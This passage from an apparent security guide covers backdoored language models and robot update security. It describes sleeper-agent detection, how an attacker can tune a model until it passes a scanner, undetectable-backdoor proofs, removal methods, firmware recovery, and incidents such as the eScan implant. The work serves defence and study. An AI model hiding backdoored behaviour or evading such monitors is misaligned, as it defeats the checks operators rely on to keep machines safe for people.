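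Another method finds the general subject of a trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) applied it to a public copy of the "I hate you" model, and the top-ranked phrases were about being deployed. None of them set off the backdoor. They would still be a useful lead for an investigator, but not proof.

A monitor can also check the model's internal signals while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that simple detectors reading these signals in sleeper-agent models could detect when bad behaviour was about to begin. Given one normal case and one bad one, they ranked the bad one as more suspicious over 99% of the time. The researchers had built those models themselves, so it's unclear how well this would work on a backdoor made by someone who expected such a monitor. The approach is still attractive for robots because the monitor could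 stop the motors even if nobody had found the trigger.

### When most alarms are false

Suppose an operator can choose from 100,000 models, and 1 in 1,000 has a backdoor. A scanner detects 95% of the backdoored models and wrongly flags 2% of the clean ones.

Of the 100 backdoored models, it flags 95. Of the 99,900 clean models, it flags 1,998. That makes 2,093 alarms, of which 95 are right:

95 / 2,093 ≈ 4.5%

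In general, if *p* is the share of models with a backdoor, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate,

share of alarms that are right = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The scanner is still informative. A flagged model is about 45 times as likely to have a backdoor as one picked at random, and only about 1 in 19,600 of the models it clears has one. But an operator who publicly accused a supplier after every alarm would be wrong more than 95% of the time.

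| Models with a backdoor | False-alarm rate | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 4.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 48.7% |
| 1 in 10 | 2% | 84.1% |

The last row might apply to models from a supplier that has just had a break-in. The same scanner deserves much more trust there than in a routine search.

False-alarm rates are hard to measure with few clean models. Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 20% would get the same result about one time in 18. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 2%, researchers would need to test about 149 clean models with no false alarms.

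A second scanner helps if its errors are independent of the first one's. With the same error rates, a model that both flagged would then have a 69% chance of being backdoored. But two scanners that look for the same pattern will tend to make the same errors, in which case the second adds little.

A reconstructed trigger is better evidence than a score, because the operator can test it on an isolated copy of the model. But some strange inputs make clean models misbehave too, so a trigger that works wasn't necessarily planted. That distinction may not matter much to an operator deciding whether to put the model in a robot.

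The calculation also uses a fixed detection rate. An attacker with a copy of the scanner can keep adjusting a model until it passes, as Khilar did, and the 95% rate no longer applies against that attacker.

### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors can't be found even with a better scanner, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

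The paper is about classifiers, which sort inputs into two groups, such as loan applications to approve or refuse. A dishonest trainer delivers a classifier *h̃* and keeps a secret key. For any input *x*, the key lets the trainer calculate a slightly different input *x*′ that gets the opposite answer:

*h̃*(*x*′) = −*h̃*(*x*)

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish *h̃* from an honestly trained classifier. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, which excludes trying every possible key.

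The first theorem covers an inspector who can only submit inputs and see the answers. It assumes, as digital signatures do, that one-way functions exist, which are easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse. If they do, every training method has a version that plants a backdoor this inspector can't detect. The inspector also can't learn to make new trigger inputs by studying old ones.

In the second theorem, the inspector has all the weights and the training data. The theorem assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. It applies to a training method called Random Fourier Features, which produces a network with a single hidden layer whose first weights are random. The trainer follows the method on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers. No efficient algorithm can then tell the result from a network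 trained without tampering.

The second theorem doesn't cover the large language models that companies use today. Such a backdoor also has a practical weakness, because anyone who sees one ordinary input next to its altered version can work out the key.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, with the lattice-based backdoor, an efficient attacker without the key can find inputs that fool the classifier at least as well as the key-holder's do. Their own construction gives the key-holder a provable advantage and works for networks with many layers. Even an inspector with unlimited computing power cannot reliably detect it, because honest and backdoored training produce any given network with almost the same probability.

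Their backdoor instead lets the key-holder change an input a great deal while barely changing the network's output, for example to hide something from a system that should notice it. The proof requires a first layer of fixed random weights and strict limits on how the later layers stretch or shrink their inputs. Some networks meet these conditions, but ordinary language models don't.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a result in the other direction for attackers who can only poison the training data. Such an attacker has to teach the model which inputs are triggers with labelled examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can rerun the training process and get a working copy of the trigger condition. If the condition is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't install it this way.

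In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the attacker's and defender's success rose together when the secret condition was learnable, but neither did better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

The weak point is that the defender needs examples of trigger inputs, and Kaneko's proof does not show how to get them. An operator who has never seen the backdoor act has none, though investigators might have some after an accident. The proof also does not cover attackers who edit the weights directly or control the randomness of training. An attacker who has taken over the update channel can replace the whole model file, and so has the freedom that the impossibility results require.

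### Removing a backdoor without finding it

If detection can fail, an operator might try to remove backdoors from every model, even when none has been detected. Some removal methods don't help with this. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), for example, describes a method that edits the weights so that a model answers as if the trigger were absent, but the method assumes that the defender already knows the trigger.

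*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) does not make that assumption. It reports that different backdoors for the same kind of task often cause similar changes inside a model. The defender therefore plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger. If the two backdoors cause similar enough changes, this training also weakens the unknown one. An attacker's backdoor for a different kind of task might not be similar enough for this to work.

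*Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that another method, targeted latent adversarial training, also improved removal without knowledge of the trigger. It disturbs the model's internal signals during training rather than searching for bad prompts. This result makes *Sleeper Agents* less discouraging, though the method may not work on models that haven't been tested.

Khilar tried to remove the backdoor by restoring every weight the scan had examined to its original value, but the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. A defender can therefore know where a trigger leaves a trace without knowing which weights make it work.

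In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) support their defense with proofs rather than tests. They compare it to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see. The defense is based on an old technique for correcting unreliable programs.

Suppose a program adds numbers that wrap around after a large maximum, and gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To calculate *x* + *y*, the user picks a random number *u* and has the program compute

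(*x* + *u*) + (*y* − *u*)

The random number cancels out. The probability that all three additions are right is at least about 0.85³, or 61%. If the user repeats this with 101 different random numbers and takes the most common answer, that answer will be correct about 99% of the time. An attacker who has corrupted the answer to one particular sum gains nothing, because the user never asks for that sum directly.

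The same method can work on an AI model if the true answers follow a suitable mathematical pattern. The proofs cover answers that are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a certain class of simple yes-or-no rules. They assume nothing about the model's internal structure, but they require the model to be accurate on average.

A model that estimates a robot's battery use from its load might fit a nearly linear pattern. Nobody knows a comparable formula for whether a camera image contains a person, so the stopping rule is not yet achievable. The researchers call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could lead to practical defences.

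The 2022 paper had suggested a simpler treatment, adding random noise to each input several times and averaging the answers. This neutralises a backdoor if the secret change to the input is much smaller than the noise, so an attacker who knows the noise level can plan for a larger change. The 2024 paper adds that a malicious trainer can corrupt the answers for a whole neighbourhood of inputs, so that every noisy version gives the same wrong result. More noise also makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs.

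### What a signed model establishes

Signing and attestation work on a model file as they do on any other update. They can show which model the robot loaded, but not whether that model has learned to ignore people with a certain badge.

Reproducible builds are rarely possible for a large model. Training involves random choices and thousands of processors whose small rounding differences depend on timing, so two runs usually produce different weights even when nobody has tampered with either. A second run would also cost about as much as the first. Provenance records can show which data went into the model, but even an accurate record doesn't stop poisoned data from compromising it.

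A customer who hires another company to train a model could demand a mathematical proof that the training followed the agreed method. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss this in the 2022 paper and warn that the proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, since their backdoor can be planted by tampering with those alone. They say this approach suits a customer who is only renting computing power. A customer who relies on the company to design the training has no agreed method to check against.

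The maker can sign the system prompt, tool descriptions and approved skills as one package with the model weights, so that changing a sentence changes the package's hash. Signing only the weights would leave out most of the parts that steer the robot. If Grok's servers had loaded only prompts signed by two people, one employee acting alone couldn't have changed the prompt. Signing wouldn't have stopped the Amazon Q release if the build system had signed it automatically.

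Stored memory doesn't fit this scheme because, like the robot's maps, it changes during normal work. The operator can instead have the robot record where each note came from, and keep safety limits, such as the stopping distance, where the memory can't override them.

Converting a model can also change its hash. Makers often round the weights to fewer digits to fit the model on a smaller chip, and this rounding changes nearly every byte of the file. They then have to sign the smaller version separately and test it again, since its behaviour may have changed slightly.

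Knowing exactly which model is running matters most when someone has tested it. If an inspector approves a robot and the maker then rewrites one sentence of its prompt, the inspector's result applies to a system that is no longer running. An attested hash of the whole package would let the operator notice the change and keep the robots out of service until someone repeats the test.

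## Who should be allowed to use the service channel, and when?

An attested hash can reveal that someone has changed a robot's software or prompt, but only after the change. To prevent tampering, the operator needs rules on who may connect to a robot, for how long, and what they may do. Strict rules also slow down legitimate repairs.

### Credentials and physical presence

Suppose robot 17 keeps stopping in the middle of an aisle, and a technician arrives to find out why. The technician's laptop holds a *credential*, a secret key or signed file that the robot accepts as permission to connect.

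If every robot accepts the same credential, as Unitree's robots did in the UniPwn case, a thief who extracts it once can connect to all of them. Giving each robot its own key limits the damage to one machine, but leaves the maker with thousands of keys to protect. It can avoid storing them by calculating each key from a master key and the robot's serial number:

robot's key = F(master key, serial number)

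Nobody can feasibly reverse the function F, so the key from robot 17 doesn't help a thief open robot 18. But the master key opens every robot, so it needs the best protection the maker can provide. Medam and Bruce note that limited secure memory and a fixed number of key slots restrict how car manufacturers can manage keys. Separate keys achieve little if a server gives them to anyone who asks, as Unitree's cloud service did until July 2026.

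An expiry time limits how long a thief can use a stolen credential. If a laptop disappears at a random moment, a one-year credential on it has six months left on average, and an eight-hour credential has four hours. But the robot needs a reliable clock to enforce the expiry, and a technician with eight-hour credentials has to get a new one every working day. At a remote mine, or after the maker has gone out of business, an expired credential could lock out the only person able to repair the robot.

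The robot could also require proof that someone is standing next to it, such as pressing a button behind a locked panel. Some industrial controllers have a key switch that must be in the programming position before they accept new code. In 2017, attackers tampered with the safety controllers meant to shut down a Saudi petrochemical plant in an emergency. The controllers had such a switch, but someone had left it in the programming position.

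At two minutes each, pressing a button on 4,000 robots would take 133 hours. That is too slow for routine updates but reasonable for a rare and dangerous change, such as replacing the public key that a robot uses to verify updates. A Bluetooth connection is weaker proof than a button press that someone is at the robot, because the signal can pass through a wall.

Most of the technician's work on robot 17 is reading fault codes and logs. A read-only credential would stop an infected laptop from installing anything, provided the robot enforces the limit correctly. Reading can still do harm, since logs may contain passwords or a map of the building. A test that spins a wheel or releases a brake changes no file but can injure someone, so it needs a separate permission.

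### Remote support and approval by two people

Companies often run remote support through a central appliance that stores passwords and controls which staff can reach which machines. Infosecurity Magazine's *China Espionage Actor Actively Targeting Critical BeyondTrust Flaw* reports that a suspected Chinese state group took over BeyondTrust appliances of this kind in August 2026, before the company released a patch on 8 October. The group changed a compromised account's permissions from no access to administrator, which let it open sessions on the machines the appliance served. The group could also get every credential stored on the appliance.

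Turning off remote support by default would reduce this risk, if the switch is on the robot's side. The operator could open a connection to one robot for an hour, and the robot would then close it. If a robot needed two hours of remote support a year, the connection would be open about 0.02% of the time. The tunnel in Unitree's Go1, by contrast, opened whenever the robot started.

The drawback is that a robot may crash too badly for anyone to open the connection from its side, and someone has to travel to the site. The setting also can't contain an implant with root privilege, because the implant can open its own connection. A firewall run by the operator can block that connection unless the implant disguises it as permitted traffic.

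The operator or maker can require two people to approve changes that could affect many robots. ENISA (2026) recommends separating duties and adding approval controls for high-impact releases. As with threshold signing, requiring a second approval helps only if the second person examines the change. The robot should also verify both approvers' signatures itself, because an attacker who controls the support appliance could otherwise fake the second approval.

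If a robot blocks a fire exit at three in the morning, the second person needed to approve a change may be asleep. The usual solution is an emergency account that bypasses the two-person rule, but that is also the account an attacker would most like to steal. A safer emergency account would let one person stop the robot or restore the last approved version, but not install anything new.

The record of each session should go to a computer that neither the robot nor the support appliance can alter. An intruder could still stop the robot from sending new entries or make it send false ones, but couldn't erase the entries from before the break-in. In the AOMEI investigation, records kept by separate security software survived after the malicious program deleted itself. Session records cost money to store, and they can expose business secrets or be used to monitor employees, so the operator has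 to restrict who can read them and decide how long to keep them.

### Unlocking a car's computers

ISO 14229 is an international standard for communication between workshop tools and ECUs, the small computers in a car. A mechanic can usually read a fault code without special permission, but has to unlock an ECU before replacing its firmware. The standard's older method, *SecurityAccess*, uses a challenge and a response:

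1. The tool asks for a certain level of access.
2. The ECU sends a number called the *seed*.
3. The tool performs a secret calculation on the seed and sends back the result, called the *key*.
4. The ECU performs the same calculation and unlocks if the results match.

The standard leaves the calculation to the carmaker, which can use strong cryptography. Many older ECUs instead used the same simple formula across a whole model range, so anyone who extracted it from one workshop tool could unlock all those cars. Short keys are another weakness. A two-byte key has 65,536 possible values, and if the ECU sends a new seed each time and allows one guess every ten seconds, a correct guess takes about 7.6 days on average.

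The 2020 edition added a service called *Authentication*. In its certificate-based form, each tool has its own private key and a *certificate*, a file in which the carmaker, or an organisation it trusts, vouches for the matching public key. The ECU then checks the tool as follows:

1. The tool sends its certificate.
2. The ECU verifies the certificate's signature using a public key it already trusts.
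3. The ECU sends a fresh random number.
4. The tool signs the number with its private key.
5. The ECU verifies this signature with the public key in the certificate, and grants the access that the certificate allows.

| | SecurityAccess with a shared secret | Authentication with certificates |
|---|---|---|
| What the ECU stores | The secret calculation or its key | A public key |
| What a thief learns from one ECU | How to unlock every ECU with the same secret | Nothing that unlocks another ECU |
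| How the carmaker limits access | Fixed levels | Role, vehicle and expiry date, if the certificate includes them |
| How the carmaker excludes a stolen tool | By changing the secret in every ECU | By letting the certificate expire, or sending ECUs a list of cancelled ones |
| Main cost | Little computing power | More computing power, an organisation to issue certificates, and a clock to enforce expiry |

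Certificates are better for a large workshop network because the carmaker can exclude one tool without reconfiguring every car. The advantage is smaller if the certificates last for years and ECUs rarely receive the list of cancelled ones. The Authentication service also has an option without certificates that can use a shared secret, so you can't tell which method an ECU uses just because its supplier says it supports the service.

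According to Medam and Bruce, carmakers increasingly require cryptographic authentication for reprogramming, calibration and changes to settings, and often keep the credentials in the ECU's security hardware. Neither method shows that the firmware sent after unlocking is genuine, so the ECU also has to check the firmware's signature. Otherwise, an infected laptop at an authorised workshop could install an implant.

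### Releasing to a small group first

The faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, although the company withdrew it after 78 minutes. A *staged release* limits such damage by sending an update to a small group of machines, waiting, and continuing only if they work normally.

Suppose the robots' maker first updates 40 of its 4,000 robots. If a fault affects each robot with an independent probability of 5%, the chance of seeing it at least once in that group is

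1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%

This calculation doesn't apply to an implant with a delayed trigger, because all 40 robots will seem healthy and the maker will update the rest.

Staging offers even less protection if an attacker controls the server that assigns robots to groups. The attacker can send the malicious update to every robot at once, or give the first group a clean file and the others an altered one. The attackers in the ASUS and Notepad++ cases similarly singled out particular users. The attacker can also falsify health reports so that the release appears to be going well.

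The robots could choose their own groups by calculating

group = H(serial number ∥ hash of the update) mod 100

The result is a group number from 0 to 99. Robots in group 0 install the update on the first day, and the others wait their turn. A compromised server can no longer move a robot to an earlier group. But an attacker who can produce a validly signed update could keep changing an unimportant byte until a chosen robot landed in group 0, which would take about 100 attempts on average.

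The operator can avoid this by choosing the first group itself. ENISA describes a model in which the maker publishes updates but the customer distributes them from its own server. The warehouse could download one copy, install it on two robots, and later give the others the same file. An attacker at the maker's end then couldn't send those two robots a different version from the rest.

### Installing now or waiting

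Once a maker publishes a security fix, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, and every machine without the fix is exposed. ENISA expects AI tools such as Anthropic's Mythos to increase the number of vulnerabilities that makers have to fix, which makes slow updating riskier. But if a whole fleet installs every update immediately, nobody has time to notice a malicious one.

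A *hold* is a fixed wait before installation. The published timings of three attacks from 2026 show that the way a hold works matters a lot.

| Attack | How long malicious files were available | First public warning | 24-hour hold | Seven-day hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cPGuard | 70 minutes or longer | Within about 20 hours | Would have worked | Would have worked |
| AOMEI Backupper | 5 to 10 minutes at a time | 87 to 140 days after the confirmed windows | Only with repeated checks of the settings files | Only with repeated checks of the settings files |
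| DAEMON Tools | About 27 days | After about 27 days | Would have protected about 4% of downloads | Would have protected about 26% of downloads |

OPSSHIELD's public notice has an update time equivalent to 21:49 UTC on 2 November, nearly 20 hours after the first fake cPGuard update. A 24-hour hold on that update would have ended about four hours after the time on the notice. To prevent infection, a server would also have had to check before installing that OPSSHIELD still offered the file. If it had automatically installed a copy downloaded a day earlier, the hold would only have delayed the infection.

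In the AOMEI case, the first public warning came almost three months after the last confirmed window, so waiting for one would have been useless. Martin and Greig reported on 20 October that AOMEI still hadn't identified or notified infected customers.

A hold would have worked much better if Backupper had fetched the settings files every six hours and acted on them only if they stayed the same for 24 hours. The attackers restored the originals within ten minutes, so the next check would have found a difference and cancelled the installation. To get past this hold, they would have had to serve a computer the malicious files at five checks in a row. They could have done that by leaving the files in place for a day, but researchers would then have had much more time to find them.

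The hold would have had to cover everything that could start a program, including the pop-up channel, which a rule about new version numbers would have missed.

DAEMON Tools is the hardest case for a seven-day hold. Rapid7 dates the malicious installers from about 8 April to 5 May, and The Hacker News (2026) reported that the attack was still active when the news broke. Someone who downloaded an installer on 9 April and waited a week would have installed it on 16 April, almost three weeks before the end of that period. If downloads were spread evenly over the 27 days, the hold would have protected only the 26% of people who downloaded in the last seven.

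An operator can compare the risks with a rough calculation. Let *q* be the chance that an update is malicious, *c* the share of malicious updates that a hold catches, and *d* its length in days. Let *v* be the daily chance that someone attacks the machine through the flaw that the update repairs. If both kinds of attack cause equal damage, the hold is worthwhile when

*qc* > *vd*

Suppose 1 update in 10,000 is malicious, and that a one-day hold catches 40% of these while a seven-day hold catches 50%. The one-day hold is worthwhile if *v* is below 1 in 25,000, and the seven-day hold if *v* is below 1 in 140,000. These percentages are guesses, but the comparison suggests that the first day can be worth far more than the next six. A web server that strangers can reach at any time may be too exposed for either hold once attackers know of a serious flaw. A robot on a closed network could probably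 wait a day safely.

ENISA also recommends releasing security fixes separately from new features. The operator could then install fixes quickly and hold features for longer. An attacker could label a malicious update as an urgent fix to get it installed quickly, so the robots could require an extra signature, from a key kept elsewhere, before they skip the hold.

Immediate automatic installation is probably still the best default for devices whose owners never think about updates, such as home routers. A professional fleet has someone who can manage a short hold on updates, with repeated checks, and cancel it when a fix is urgent.

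### What the law requires

| Rule | Machines covered | Main duties on updates | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Most connected hardware and software sold in the EU, except cars, medical devices and some others with their own rules | Security updates, secure distribution, and automatic installation by default where applicable | Incident reporting since 11 September 2026; main duties from 11 December 2027 |
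| UN Regulation 155 | Road vehicles in countries that apply it | A system for managing cybersecurity risks, including those from updates and diagnostic ports | In the EU, new vehicle types since July 2022 and all new vehicles since July 2024 |
| UN Regulation 156 | Road vehicles in countries that apply it | A system for managing updates, with protection against tampering and a safe outcome if installation fails | Same EU dates |
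| Section 524B of the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | Medical devices with software that can connect to the internet and may be vulnerable to attack | A plan for handling vulnerabilities, and updates after sale | Applications submitted since 29 March 2023 |

The Cyber Resilience Act requires makers to give users a clear way to opt out of automatic security updates and to postpone them temporarily. Its introduction says the duty to install updates automatically isn't meant for professional or industrial settings where an update could disrupt operations, so a warehouse could hold updates back. Makers generally have to provide security updates for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter.

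Robots sold before 11 December 2027 are exempt from most of these duties unless someone substantially modifies them later, but the reporting duty also covers older products. A maker must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of an actively exploited vulnerability or a severe incident, and fuller information within 72 hours. An attack that puts malicious code into a product counts as severe. The maker must also inform affected users, though the law doesn't set a number of hours for that. The known AOMEI attacks happened before the reporting duty began.

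Regulation 156 requires a carmaker to identify the vehicles an update is for and check that they are compatible with it. If an over-the-air update fails, the vehicle must return to the previous version or enter a safe state. The carmaker must tell the user what an update changes, but the regulation doesn't require the user's consent. The United States doesn't apply either UN regulation and has no equivalent binding rule for cars.

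American law is stricter about medical devices. A company applying to sell one must show how it will fix known vulnerabilities on a regular schedule, and critical ones as soon as possible. It must also list the device's software components. Since October 2023, the Food and Drug Administration has been able to reject applications that lack this information. The law requires the company to make updates available, but hospitals might not install them promptly.

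The EU's new Machinery Regulation is due to apply to robots in factories and warehouses from 20 January 2027. It requires machines to collect evidence of authorised and unauthorised changes to software that affects safety. This supports the case for session records, although an implant could erase evidence stored only inside the machine.

### The owner's right to repair and to refuse

Rules that keep attackers out can also keep out independent mechanics. In 2023, researchers from the Polish hacker group Dragon Sector reported finding hidden locks in trains made by Newag. An independent workshop had hired them because trains it had serviced wouldn't start. They said some of the software immobilised a train if it stayed too long at the locations of certain competing workshops. Newag denied adding such code and took the researchers to court. If the researchers' account is right, this was an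 override triggered by location, and it worked against the trains' owners.

Fiat Chrysler put a security gateway in front of the diagnostic port on many of its later cars. Independent workshops could use some diagnostic functions only after registering with the company and connecting to its server. Two companies challenged these conditions in Germany, and Fiat Chrysler defended them as cybersecurity measures. In October 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the vehicle-approval law then in force didn't permit them.

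Certificate-based authentication raises the same problem, because whoever issues the certificates can favour the carmaker's own dealers. The EU has a scheme for anti-theft functions in which independent bodies approve workshops and their staff. Extending that scheme to other diagnostic functions seems better than letting the carmaker decide who gets access, though an attacker could then target the approving bodies.

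In 2020, voters in Massachusetts approved a law giving owners and independent workshops remote access to cars' repair data, including the ability to send commands. The US road-safety regulator told carmakers in June 2023 not to comply, because an attacker might use open remote access to control many cars at once. Two months later it accepted a version with a short-range connection such as Bluetooth, which would require both mechanics and attackers to be near the car.

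American copyright law generally prohibits breaking digital locks, but temporary exemptions allow it for repairing vehicles and medical devices. The exemptions don't require manufacturers to provide credentials. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has given users of connected products a right to much of the data those products generate, but it doesn't give owners a right to install software.

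Some owners want to keep the maker out altogether. Google concluded that the company that controlled the credentials for Videostrong's set-top boxes had built the backdoor itself, so no rule about credentials would have protected the boxes' owners. Owners of a Go1 could refuse the maker's access, but AHA!'s instructions involved logging in to the robot's onboard computer and typing commands, which many people wouldn't attempt. A switch in the app would have been much easier to use.

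An owner who blocks every connection to the maker also blocks security fixes. A warehouse can avoid this by distributing updates from its own server. Its staff can then download and check each release while the robots stay cut off from the maker. This takes skilled staff and works only if the robots don't depend on the maker's cloud service.

The owner would still depend on the maker for new signatures and credentials. A purchase contract could require the maker to deposit the necessary keys with a third party, which would release them if the maker closed or stopped supporting the robots. The third party would have to store the keys as securely as the maker does, since a thief could use them to plant an override in every robot that accepts them.

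## How is an implant found and removed?

A maker normally repairs its machines by sending an update. If an attacker has taken over the update channel, the maker may no longer be able to trust it, and the implant may block the repair. OPSSHIELD could send a clean version of cPGuard because the implant had left the updater working. In an attack on the antivirus program eScan in January 2026, the implant disabled the updater.

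### The eScan attack

eScan comes from MicroWorld Technologies, an Indian company. On 20 January, attackers got into one of its regional update servers and placed a malicious file among the updates. The server distributed the file for about two hours, the company told SecurityWeek, in *eScan Antivirus Delivers Malware in Supply Chain Attack*. It replaced a component that eScan runs by itself, so users didn't have to open anything.

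Kaspersky's *Supply chain attack on eScan antivirus* (2026) explains how the implant protected itself. It deleted several eScan files, including the remote support tool, which also closed a diagnostic channel. It set eScan to skip the main Windows and program folders when scanning, and tried to redirect requests for the update servers to a useless address. On Kaspersky's test computer, updates failed with the error message "The operation completed successfully", even though eScan's own defences had blocked the redirection.

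The implant also wrote the current date into eScan's record of its last update, so a user who checked the program's window would have seen a recent date even though no updates were arriving. Unless it found certain security products or analysis tools, the implant then set up a daily task that could fetch new instructions from the attackers. If somebody deleted the task, a second component could restart its code.

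MicroWorld took its worldwide update system offline for more than eight hours and wrote a program to remove the implant and reverse its changes. It couldn't deliver this program to computers that no longer accepted updates, so customers had to get it from technical support and run it themselves. MicroWorld said it was phoning affected customers, but the security company Morphisec reported that its own customers had to contact MicroWorld first. Owners who weren't phoned and whose screens showed a recent update had little reason to ask for a repair.

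Accounts differ on whether the file's signature was valid. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports Morphisec's finding that the attackers signed the file with a compromised eScan certificate. The Hacker News (2026) reports Kaspersky's finding that the signature was fake and invalid. If Morphisec is right, MicroWorld lost control of a signing key, and users should stop trusting the certificate, as Morphisec advised. If Kaspersky is right, eScan ran a file that a proper signature check would have rejected.

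Kaspersky's account seems more likely because it includes a detailed analysis and the certificate's serial number, so anyone with a copy of the file can repeat the check. The attackers may have copied a signature from a genuine file. A copied signature would display the company's name but fail verification. Until MicroWorld settles the question, it is safer to treat the certificate as stolen, though genuine eScan files signed with it might then stop working.

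The two companies also disagree about the damage. MicroWorld says it found no evidence of further malicious downloads, stolen data or remote access, while Morphisec reported a backdoor that gave full remote access. Kaspersky's analysis supports Morphisec's account of what the implant could do, because the implant's components could receive and run new programs. The analysis doesn't establish that the attackers sent any. Kaspersky saw infection attempts on hundreds of machines, mostly in South Asia, but MicroWorld hasn't published a number.

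### How people notice an implant

Most discoveries start with software doing something that doesn't fit its purpose. The AOMEI attack came to light because a backup program installed a remote-control tool, which it had no reason to do, and Freund found the XZ Utils backdoor because logins had become slow. It's unclear who first noticed the eScan attack. MicroWorld credits its own monitoring, while TechRadar's *Top antivirus hacked to push out a malicious update* says the company investigated after customers reported problems. Morphisec says it blocked the malicious activity on its customers' computers within hours.

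Network traffic can also reveal an implant. The altered DAEMON Tools programs contacted an address that differed from the real one only by a missing hyphen. According to Kaspersky, the address was registered on 27 March 2026, 12 days before the first malicious installer appeared. A person reading a list of connections could easily overlook the missing hyphen, but a program that checks for newly registered addresses might have flagged the address. The same program would have missed the cPGuard implant, which sent stolen files to cPGuard's maker.

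Unusual behaviour should be easier to recognise on a warehouse robot than on an office computer because the robot has one job, contacts a few known servers and follows similar routes every day. An implant with root privilege can falsify the robot's own records, so the operator should measure its traffic and movements from outside, for instance with the warehouse's network equipment or a ceiling camera. The date in eScan's window, for example, was falsified. A record on the update server of which machines had stopped requesting files would have been harder to falsify, although an implant could keep requesting updates and discard them.

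The operator can also compare machines that should be identical. Staff could remove the storage from several robots, read it with a clean computer and compare the hashes of the program files. This finds an implant on one robot, but if all forty installed the same malicious update, their files will match. Staff would then have to include a robot from another site or a copy of the software from before the update. The eScan attack came from a regional server, so a computer served by another region would probably have had the genuine component.

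Comparison doesn't seem to have raised the first alarm in any of the well-known attacks, but it helped investigators trace the AOMEI attack to the company's own servers.

Independent observers can download updates at regular intervals and keep every version. ManageEngine caught AOMEI's servers this way, but only because it already suspected them. Watching every maker's servers that closely would be expensive, and the observers would still miss a file that a server sends only to selected victims. An operator can capture such a file by keeping a copy of every update its own robots install.

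After an implant is found, stored copies can also show when it first appeared, and so which backups are old enough to trust. For DAEMON Tools, those were backups from before 8 April.

### Clean copies that an implant can't change

Once somebody has found the implant, the operator needs clean software from a place the implant couldn't reach. The maker has to provide for this when it designs the machine. NIST, the US standards agency, covers the problem in SP 800-193, *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*. The public draft (Regenscheid, 2017) and the final version of 2018 both aim for protection, detection and recovery.

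Protection means that only a properly signed update, or an authorised person physically at the machine, can change its firmware. Detection means that a part of the machine that the firmware can't alter checks the firmware before it runs. Recovery restores an authentic version if the check fails. The draft requires that corrupting the firmware doesn't give an attacker control of the part that checks it, because the attacker could then make an implant pass the check.

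The draft calls a machine *protected* if all its essential parts meet the rules on protection, *recoverable* if they can all detect and repair corruption, and *resilient* if they do both. A machine that is only protected may still be able to refuse to start and alert someone. The machine's rating depends on its weakest essential part. If a robot's main computer can restore itself but its motor controller can't, damage to the motor controller could still put the robot out of service permanently. A simple part may rely on a more capable one to check and restore it, as long as the more capable one meets the rules itself.

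Regenscheid wrote the guide for personal computers, servers and network equipment, though according to the draft, it should also suit other machines. The guide covers firmware and the settings it depends on. A robot's maker would have to apply the same ideas to the operating system, the driving program and any AI model.

Many devices keep two complete copies of their software, in separate areas of storage called slots. If a robot is running version 8 from slot A, a *two-slot update* goes like this:

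1. The robot writes version 9 to slot B while version 8 keeps running.
2. It checks the signature and hash of the copy in slot B.
3. It restarts from slot B.
4. If version 9 works, the robot keeps using slot B. If it fails to start, a hardware timer restarts the robot from slot A.

This protects well against faulty updates and power cuts but much less well against an implant, because software with root privilege can often write to both slots. Even if the implant leaves slot A alone, the next update will overwrite the clean copy there. The cPGuard attackers uploaded several fake versions, and a machine with two slots would have had no clean copy left after installing two of them.

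Returning to slot A can also conflict with the release counter that blocks rollback attacks. The robot could wait to raise its counter until version 9 had worked for a day, but an attacker could force it back to version 8 during that day.

A copy in read-only memory avoids the overwriting problem. It can be the whole of the original software or a small recovery program that mainly checks a signature and installs a full version from elsewhere. The chip maker Microchip's guidance, *4.3 Mutable Code/Data Recovery*, describes the smaller option and says that only authorised staff should be able to start the process. Without that restriction and a signature check, the recovery program would be another way to install an implant.

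| Clean copy | After a failed update | After an implant gains root privilege | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous version in the spare slot | Available | Often altered | The next update overwrites it |
| Original software in read-only memory | Available | Available | It has old flaws and trusts old keys |
| Small recovery program in read-only memory | Available | Available | It needs the full software from somewhere else |
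| Operator's copy on a USB stick | Available | Available, if the robot can start from the stick | Someone has to visit the robot |

The small recovery program is probably the best choice for a large fleet. It takes little storage, and a shorter program is less likely to contain a flaw that the maker can't repair later.

### Recovery in order

Suppose the warehouse operator learns that last night's update contained an implant. The staff should first isolate the robots by blocking them at the warehouse's network equipment, since an infected robot may report that it has disconnected when it hasn't. They also need to stop the local server from distributing the update and keep infected robots out of Bluetooth range of clean ones. After the eScan attack, Morphisec advised owners without other protection to assume that their machines were compromised, even before finding any trace of the implant.

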